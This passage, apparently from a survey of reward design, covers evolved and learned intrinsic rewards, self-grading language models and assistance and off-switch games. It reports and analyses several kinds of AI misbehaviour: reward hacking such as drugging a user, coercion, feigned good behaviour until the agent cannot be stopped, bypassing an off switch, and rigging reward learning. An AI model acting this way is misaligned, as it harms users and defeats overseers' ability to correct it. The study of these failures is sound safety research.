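J^{ex+in} is the return the agent can expect from both rewards together, and J^{ex} is the return from the task alone. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest, and α and β set the size of the steps. So the policy moves towards more of both rewards, and then the intrinsic reward moves in whatever direction would have made the new policy better at the task. The chain rule supplies that direction:

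∇_η J^{ex} = ∇_θ′ J^{ex} · ∇_η θ′

The first factor is how much the task score would change if the policy changed. The second is how much the policy would have changed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different.

On each of 15 Atari video games, agents with a learned intrinsic reward scored higher than ordinary agents, and on nine games they did so by more than 10%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tuned its extra settings for each game and reported the best results. They did no such tuning on five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The method improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged "ant". When they trained the robots' policies on the intrinsic reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better, so the learned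 reward must have captured much of what the task required.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to whole lifetimes. They gave the reward network access to an agent's entire history so far, and trained it over many lives to maximise each life's total extrinsic reward. In one task, an agent spent 200 episodes in a set of rooms with an invisible goal that never moved. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there in every later episode. Standard hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal.

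In another task, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for choosing the better object. This weakened the agent's habit of choosing it, so the agent adapted quickly after each swap.

Zheng and colleagues also compared passing on a reward with passing on a ready-made policy. When nothing else changed, RL², a method that passes on a policy, did better because its agents already knew how to move around. When the researchers swapped the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down, the inherited policies did badly, but new agents could still learn from the inherited reward. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents with a different learning algorithm, because it specifies which situations are worth reaching regardless of how an agent reaches them.

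### Selection without a score

In all these experiments, a program computes each agent's fitness and uses the result to choose between rewards. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, did without a score. Their agents live together in a simulated enclosure, gaining energy from food and losing it by moving and simply by staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The child starts with a random policy, so it inherits none of its parent's skills. It does inherit, with small mutations, two weights that define its reward at each step:

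reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force of movement)

Both weights started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, w_food was positive for almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. Mutation alone would have produced negative weights about as often as positive ones, so this is good evidence of selection.

The weight on movement was less predictable. In three runs it became slightly negative, as expected if saving energy helps. In the other two it became strongly positive, so those agents were rewarded for using energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this reward gets newborn agents moving before they have learned to find food.

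Other runs added a poisonous food that drained the agents' energy. In most of these runs, the agents evolved to find it rewarding, though less so than normal food. When normal food was very easy to get, the rewards hardly evolved. Selection in this world reliably set the reward that survival depended on most, but the others drifted, sometimes in a harmful direction.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, wanted rewards to respond faster than mutation allows. In the paper, creatures called Ents eat plants, mate and collect objects in a three-dimensional world, and all of them train one shared policy. An Ent's reward has seven terms, including food, offspring and pain, each with a coefficient. Every Ent inherits its mother's coefficients and a record of how much reward to expect from each term by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, it compares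 the rewards it has earned with that record. If it has earned less than expected from collecting coins, for example, it passes on a slightly lower coefficient for coins and a lower expectation. If it has earned more, it raises both.

The main test used useless coins. Bailey set the coin coefficient to 0.3, trained the Ents to collect coins, and then steadily increased the supply. Beyond about 50 new coins every ten seconds, Ents normally spend so much time collecting that they neglect food and mating. All 80 populations with fixed coefficients died out, although those that kept learning lasted longer. When mothers could adjust the coefficients, 18 of 22 populations survived. In the survivors, the coin coefficient fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. Ents that happened to collect fewer coins had more offspring, and those offspring inherited a weaker taste for coins.

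When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1, even in Ents that had never seen a vitamin and started with a coefficient close to zero. But the method needs time to work. When the coins became a strong poison and the supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died. When coins increased fast and the Ents' bodies could evolve too, none of 12 populations survived, compared with 10 of 12 when their bodies stayed the same.

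### Recent searches for robot rewards

Engineers now use similar searches to train simulated robots, often with language models writing the candidate rewards as code. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to what the robot observes. An outer loop proposes one program for the observations and another for the reward, an inner loop trains a policy with them, and a fixed metric scores the policy. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the model that proposes the rewards, based on how well the resulting policies perform.

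The main obstacle is that each candidate reward needs a full training run, because no formula can predict how good it will be. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) examined a search that followed fixed rules on seven tasks for a pair of robot hands. Of the search's 684 candidate rewards, 77% neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt to the language model. The paper proposes letting an AI agent decide what to try next.

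*R²E* (2026) uses a component called the "Explorer" to diversify the candidates, and keeps the best in a shared pool from which later generations start. Across 14 robot tasks, it did better overall than the methods it was compared with, and it solved some tasks on which they made no real progress.

### What the designer still chooses

One objection is that selection only moves the designer's choice up a level, since someone still has to write the fitness function and pick the environments. This is true of most of this research. Singh and colleagues specified the agents, fitness functions and environments themselves, and the recent robot searches all vary the reward while keeping the metric for success fixed.

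Moving the choice is still useful because a fitness function has fewer requirements to meet than a reward. A reward has to guide a beginner step by step, whereas a fitness function only has to score a completed life and can use its whole history. For example, Alice's corridor task is easy to write as a fitness function that gives one point for every lap on which the robot keeps to the same side in both corridors. A search would soon find that rewarding the robot for keeping left produces perfect scores, and therefore the behavior Alice wants, even though that reward doesn't describe her goal.

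Selection tests many rewards against the same fitness function, so it has many chances to find one that exploits a mistake in that function. Suppose a summariser's fitness were its score from the reward model. The search would then favour whatever rewards led to the highest scores, including ones that taught the summariser to write "stubbornly postponees". Human judges could catch this, but they are too slow to assess hundreds of training runs. Selection therefore suits tasks in which success can be measured quickly and accurately, and almost all the evidence for it comes from such tasks: small grids, video games and simulated robots.

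The choice of environments matters just as much. A penalty for thirst was useful because thirst prevented eating in every world that Singh and colleagues used. The reward that prepared the agent for a swap every 250 episodes was selected in worlds where the swap always happened. In a world without one, it would presumably push the agent away from a good choice for no reason.

Designers still make choices that shape the outcome when there is no fitness function. Kanagawa and Doya had to set how much energy agents used so that they could survive in the simulated world. In preliminary tests, doubling the energy needed for movement wiped out all ten populations. Bailey avoided setting a permanent objective, but chose the starting coefficients by trial and error and kept the one for pain fixed. Bailey also chose the list of things that could be rewarding, and acknowledges that the method can only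 adjust terms already on that list.

Selection does give the designer less control over the result. Bailey's coin experiment succeeded in the sense that the population survived. But coins were the only thing the Ents were rewarded for collecting that didn't benefit them, and the surviving populations largely stopped collecting them. A designer who wanted coins would have lost most of them. Reading the new coefficients might not reveal why, since Bailey argues that even a known reward function doesn't show what goal it serves. A high reward for eating, for instance, could have spread because it starves a rival species. To keep the Ents collecting coins, the designer would have to make their survival depend on it, which would mean writing a fitness function.

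## The view that agents can judge their own success

Hand-written rewards and fitness functions both depend on people who can tell good results from bad. Some researchers doubt that people can keep doing this, because there is too much work to grade and some of it will be too hard for them to assess. These researchers would have agents do more of the judging.

The shortage of graders is worst where no program can check an answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real-world language model use involves open-ended tasks such as creative writing, advice and explanations.

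Human graders may also limit a good agent. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point out that experts usually grade an action before anyone has seen its consequences. If the experts underrate a strategy, the agent learns to avoid it. An agent trained to match the experts of 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newtonian terms. Physicists got past Newton by running experiments rather than imitating each other.

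### Checking and producing

Another argument for self-grading is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Most people can check a finished sudoku much faster than they can solve it. If a language model is likewise better at judging answers than at writing them, training could use its judgement to improve its writing.

Motwani and colleagues define this *generation-verification gap* precisely. Let Q be the true quality of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's generating ability G is the average quality of a single answer. Its checking ability V_N is the average quality of the answer it picks after writing N of them. The gap is

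V_N − G

Suppose a model writes three stories worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.5. If it can recognise the best one, the gap between its pick and the average is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it picks at random, the gap is zero on average.

To look for the gap, the researchers had small Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick the story that won most often. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the picks with other stories by the same model. The picks won more than half the time even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Because the experiment used GPT-5.2's judgments as a proxy for true quality, it shows only that the small models can recognise stories that a stronger model judges to be better.

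### Rewards for curiosity and control

The oldest self-judging agents explore rather than grade answers. They compute a reward from what they observe, without anyone telling them what is worth finding.

The simplest version rewards surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. A new room is surprising at first, but as the agent's predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. This works badly near a television showing static, because every frame is a surprise and the agent may never leave.

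*Information gain* avoids this in principle by rewarding what the agent learns instead of what it fails to predict. The reward is the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

r = D_KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair and earns 1 bit. If it lands heads, the agent thinks the coin is twice as likely to be two-headed as fair, and earns only about 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, it earns nothing from further flips, although it still can't predict them. A related reward, *learning progress*, is based on how much the agent's predictions improve.

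*Empowerment* rewards control. It measures how much the agent's choice of action A can determine the next state S′:

E(s) = max over ways of choosing A of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different things could happen next, and the second is small when the agent's action determines which one happens. In the middle of an empty grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it was, so there are three possible outcomes and empowerment is about 1.58 bits. Static on a television adds no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

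In larger worlds nobody can compute this directly. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a common shortcut, in which a second network q looks at the states before and after a move and guesses which action the agent took. The reward is

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

If the agent picks one of four moves at random and the network always guesses correctly, the reward is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits. If the new state contains no information about which move was made, the network can only assign each move a probability of one quarter, and the reward is zero.

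Empowerment has its own version of the television problem. An agent may keep flipping a switch with many settings or filling a notebook with random symbols, since both are varied and fully under its control. Two agents can also keep each other rewarded by exchanging meaningless messages. Anatoly Belikov, who wrote the paper, suspects that no change to the agent will solve this for any reward based on information. Belikov proposes experiments in which actions use energy, so that an agent that plays with a switch for too long loses control of its motors and has to recharge. These experiments have no results yet.

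All of these agents perform self-assessment, one of the three abilities set out earlier. The agent computes its own score, and the score for the same event changes as it learns, but the designer wrote the formula. The designer's smaller choices matter too. Suppose a light responds only after two key presses and comes on if they differ. An agent that considers each press separately, with no memory of the other, finds that neither has any effect on average. If the designer has it consider both together, it finds that it controls the light completely.

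These formulas don't refer to what anyone wants done, so they work better as a supplement than as the whole reward. Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, takes roughly this position. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked what a general learning agent's reward should be, and Sutton called it "arbitrary". It could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. Sutton would add a component that rewards the agent for understanding its environment better.

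### Agents that set their own goals

Unlike curious agents, which pursue no particular goal, some agents choose a goal and check whether they have reached it. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. A robot arm first moves at random while a camera records the scene, and a network learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers. The robot then generates a new list, which represents a scene it could try to produce. As it acts, its reward is the negative of the distance between that list and the list for the current camera image. After enough practice, the robot can reproduce a scene from a picture that a person gives it.

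This robot sets its own criterion for success, because nobody gives it practice goals or tells it when it has reached one. But the designer chose how it generates goals and how it measures its distance from them. If the compressed image leaves out a small object, the robot can get a perfect score without having touched it. The virtual-world agent SIMA 2 does something similar with tasks described in words.

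Sutton wants to give agents much more of this freedom. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a talk in which he presented an architecture called OaK ("Options and Knowledge"). An *option* is a learned skill that may take many steps. For each feature of the world that matters, the agent sets itself the subproblem of bringing that feature about and learns an option for doing so. It also learns what each option leads to, so it can plan in large jumps instead of single movements. Sutton wants to let the agent define all its subproblems itself. It would still learn from a reward, so it would choose its intermediate goals but not its final one. Sutton acknowledges that nobody can build the full system yet. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company Keen in July 2026 to work on AI that learns in real time.

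Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that agents should assign their own rewards. Ott points out that millions of football fans feel euphoria when a ball crosses a line, although nothing in human anatomy suggests that they should. Ott concludes that people create such rewards internally, and that an agent with externally fixed rewards will stay narrow. But fans may enjoy a goal because they enjoy belonging to a group and seeing it win. If so, they have learned a new way to get an existing reward rather than created a new one, which weakens the example.

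The idea of letting agents change their final objective comes up mostly in talks. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. Sutton argued that people could live peacefully with AI agents that set their own goals, much as people live with each other, but he made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

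### Language models that grade their own answers

Language models made another kind of self-grading practical, because a model that can follow written instructions can also apply written standards. In 2022, Anthropic researchers used this ability in Constitutional AI, a method for training a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. The written standards were a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English.

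In the method's first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model to produce the rewritten answers directly. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, just as the labellers' choices did for the summariser. The researchers still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. In tests, people judged the resulting chatbot less harmful and less evasive than one trained entirely on human comparisons. This is self-assessment against principles that people wrote.

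The reward model in Constitutional AI stays the same while the chatbot trains against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University instead trained a model to grade its own answers, so the grader changed during training too. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of five using a marking scheme in its instructions. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the updated model graded the next round. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test had risen from 9.94% to 20.44%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because its answers had also more than doubled in length and automatic judges, like the one used in the test, tend to favour longer answers. Although the marking scheme stayed the same, the standard could still drift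 because the model applying it changed.

More recent methods often use *rubrics*, which are checklists of what a good answer contains. A judge can check separately whether a story has a clear plot or whether medical advice lists the side effects, which is easier to do consistently than giving a single overall mark. The judge is often a larger model than the one being trained. Motwani and colleagues wanted to avoid using a stronger model, so they used a frozen copy of the model they were training as the judge.

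In their method, the model writes eight drafts for each prompt, and the frozen copy compares every pair on a single criterion. A draft's reward is the share of the other drafts it beats, so one that beats five of the other seven earns about 0.71. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion from their rubric. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the older ones split the other half equally.

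They add criteria gradually because training on a fixed target eventually stops improving the stories. When they trained on a single criterion, the model kept getting better at it, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With a fixed rubric, improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps, while a changing rubric still produced gains after 1,000 steps.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against a model twice its size from 12.1% to 40.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it marked stories individually, it gave the trained model's a slightly lower average (40.0 out of 100,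 against 40.8).

The method also improved the model's score on HealthBench, a test of health advice, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. The researchers built their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own grading rubrics, so some of the gain may come from that overlap. In both fields the model did the grading, but people decided what to grade, in what order and for how long.

Some systems also help set the criteria for their own success. The agent in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, for example, writes its own rubrics. Other methods use no written criteria and instead reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

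### Rewards from experience

A model that grades its own stories still relies on an opinion. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions instead. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty. They call the second signal a *grounded reward*, because it measures what the agent's action did in the world. Exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits and a patient's report of pain can serve as grounded rewards.

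AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, is an example of this kind of learning. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs, derived from years of work by human mathematicians, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Because that system could check every step, AlphaProof could try ideas that no human grader had approved.

A general assistant needs more than one signal, because its users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that observes the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and outputs a reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, a very simple version might be

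r = w₁ × (hours of sleep) + w₂ × (steps taken) − w₃ × (resting heart rate)

The agent learns to maximise r, while the system adjusts the weights to increase the satisfaction that the user reports. If the user complains of exhaustion, w₂ should fall. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top level and signals from the world at the bottom level. Zheng and colleagues used a similar method for video games, with the task score instead of the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

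The system sets its own criterion at the lower level, but the user remains the judge at the upper level. Designers still decide which signals the network can read and what counts as satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they think an adjustable reward makes agents safer. If an agent started turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other, and accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

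Investors take the approach seriously. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's valuation at $5 billion.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience in this way. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed rewards would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

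In the fitness example, an agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker can earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Byrnes thinks adding human feedback to the reward doesn't help, because the agent can also earn more by pressuring people into giving good feedback.

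Byrnes then considers the two-level design. Suppose the upper level can choose any weights for 100 different signals. If every combination rewards some dangerous behaviour, the options form what Byrnes calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever way of choosing between them does not help.

For now, engineers can switch an agent off and correct its reward. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will treat correction as an obstacle and may behave well until nobody can stop it. Byrnes argues that today's language models are a poor guide to such agents because the models get much of their apparent kindness from human text, and an agent that learned almost everything from reward would lack that source.

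Silver gave a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, saying that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course. He added that the idea needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that nobody has said how to write "human well-being" as a reward, and that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could suppress the signs. Sutton has questioned such fears more broadly, saying in a talk that these AIs "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton have still predicted how such AIs would learn.

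Sutton and Byrnes also exchanged replies on X but did not settle the matter. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes still called the pair's treatment of rewards "cursory and flawed", but credited them with having a proposal at all.

Both sides expect the first reward function to contain mistakes, but they disagree about whether people will be able to keep fixing them. The paperclip example works only if human concern affects the reward function before the agent can interfere with it, and Silver and Sutton don't explain what would ensure this. Byrnes argues that every combination of signals is dangerous, but supports this with a handful of examples and an invitation to readers to propose a reward that can't be exploited, and reports no experiment. The argument is also strongest for an agent powerful enough to coerce its users, since a fitness app that can only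 send messages has fewer ways to cheat.

The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) makes a different criticism. It accepts that AI systems need to learn from real results but objects to putting reward at the centre, because people learn a great deal from what others tell them and a single reward number omits most of that information.

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because many people are both capable and kind, and something in the brain's reward system must make kindness feel good. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that such rewards depend partly on what people are thinking, not only on what they do. Curiosity is one of the few rewards in standard reinforcement learning that already work this way, since the same event earns a different reward depending on what the agent knows.

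## The view that agents should stay uncertain and learn the objective from people

In each of the views so far, an agent takes its current reward function at face value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues think this is the source of the problem. They would build agents that never know their objective for certain. Such an agent treats what people do, including the reward functions they write, as evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it is best "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all", and instead to design machines that provably converge on the right purpose.

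The machine still has one fixed aim: to do well according to the person's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that they want coffee should help them get it, not start wanting coffee itself.

This partly answers Byrnes's fitness example, in which an agent rewarded for its user's hours of sleep earns more reward by drugging the user. An agent of Russell's kind would treat the hours only as evidence of how well the user is doing, and sleep that the agent caused with a drug is very poor evidence of that. The answer works only if the agent interprets its evidence correctly.

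### Reading a written reward as evidence

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If it optimizes the reward as written, it may drive into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot ask what the designer probably meant. The inputs are the written reward w̃, the training environment M that she had in mind, a set of rewards she might truly want, and a model of how designers choose. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking about:

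P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M])

Here w* is the true reward, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

The output is a probability for each reward the designer might have meant. The test maps had no lava, so a true reward of −10 for lava fits what she wrote just as well as 0 or +10. The robot is left fairly sure about the rewards for grass and dirt but completely unsure about the reward for lava.

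This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot averages the possible rewards. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, so the robot would still take a short cut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made it plan for the worst of the rewards it considered likely, and it avoided the lava.

In the paper's simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy numbers for each square. Robots did worse when they first had to sort each square into one of the known terrain types, because they sometimes mistook lava for a target.

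The method makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid even a giant pot of gold, and suggest that robots should ask the designer when they meet something unfamiliar. The inference also requires a candidate reward close to the true one, and it assumes that designers' mistakes are random rather than systematic.

### Learning from a partner who knows the goal

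*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* extends the idea from written rewards to behaviour in general. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. The cooperative version is a game between a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*.

The inputs are the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, a set of possible objectives θ with a prior probability for each, and a reward that depends on θ. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. Each time the person acts, the robot updates its beliefs:

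P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The output is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most reward on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can follow its optimal policy using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ.

In their example, θ is a number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects the person to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3 and acts as if θ were 1/6. The expected value of 90 staples is then 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

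A person who understands this has a reason to teach the robot. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person accepts 0.02 less and makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a robot does not always learn best by watching an expert who ignores it.

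A robot that overlooks teaching can also be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A literal-minded robot reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted B would do it half the time. If it began with probability b for A, it now believes in A with probability

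2b / (1 + b)

For b = 1/4, this is only 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have finished B by adding a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing the person does can produce shape A.

The remedy is for the robot to treat the action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B would do better to start on top, because that rules out A, so a block at the side must mean the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in games where every goal has its own signal and sending it does not reduce the reward. Many real tasks will not meet those conditions.

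### The off-switch game

Russell has pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so almost any objective gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. Their robot has a plan and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

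Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

Deferring to a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

The difference of 0.4 is the harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

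People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

(1 − e) × 1.2 + e × (−0.4) = 1.2 − 1.6e

This drops below 0.8 once e passes 0.25, so a robot that expects the person to err more than a quarter of the time does better by acting.

The error rate at which the robot stops deferring depends on how sure it is about the plan. If it puts the probability that the plan is good at 0.95, acting is worth 1.85 and deferring is worth 1.9 − 1.95e, where e is the person's error rate, so it stops deferring once e exceeds about 2.6%. A robot that is certain about the plan defers only to someone who never errs.

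Deferring is therefore rational when the robot can learn something from the person's decision, and when the benefit of that information outweighs the harm from the person's mistakes. Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot is willing to be corrected only while it is uncertain about the objective. If it becomes confident for bad reasons, it will no longer defer when someone needs to stop it.

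Later work supports this reading. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

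In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

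| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even a perfectly rational person can be better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses the switch. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less often.

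Both games also leave out other ways of learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act.

### Steering what there is to learn

A harder problem arises when an agent learns its objective while pursuing it. If some objectives are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may gain by steering the learning towards an easy one. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when this can happen.

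They define a learning process as a rule that takes the agent's whole history and gives a probability for each possible reward function. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function is a fact about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. Otherwise it is *influenceable*. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

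Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. A banker's reward is easy to earn and worth 10, and a doctor's is worth 1. The same rule can fall into any of the three groups, depending on what the parents would say.

- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a settled fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
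- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. The process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, so the process is influenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing a parent means choosing a career. The process is riggable.

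Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on this problem in a small grid. Money was one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave each career a probability of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose objective was whatever the mother would say if asked.

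| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
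| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it wastes four moves asking her because the banker's reward counts only once it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would be inconvenient. Armstrong and colleagues also consider a version in which asking the mother loses the agent an extra point under both reward functions. The agent still asks her, because it would get 9 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice like this, which loses reward under every objective it is considering.

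But being unriggable isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

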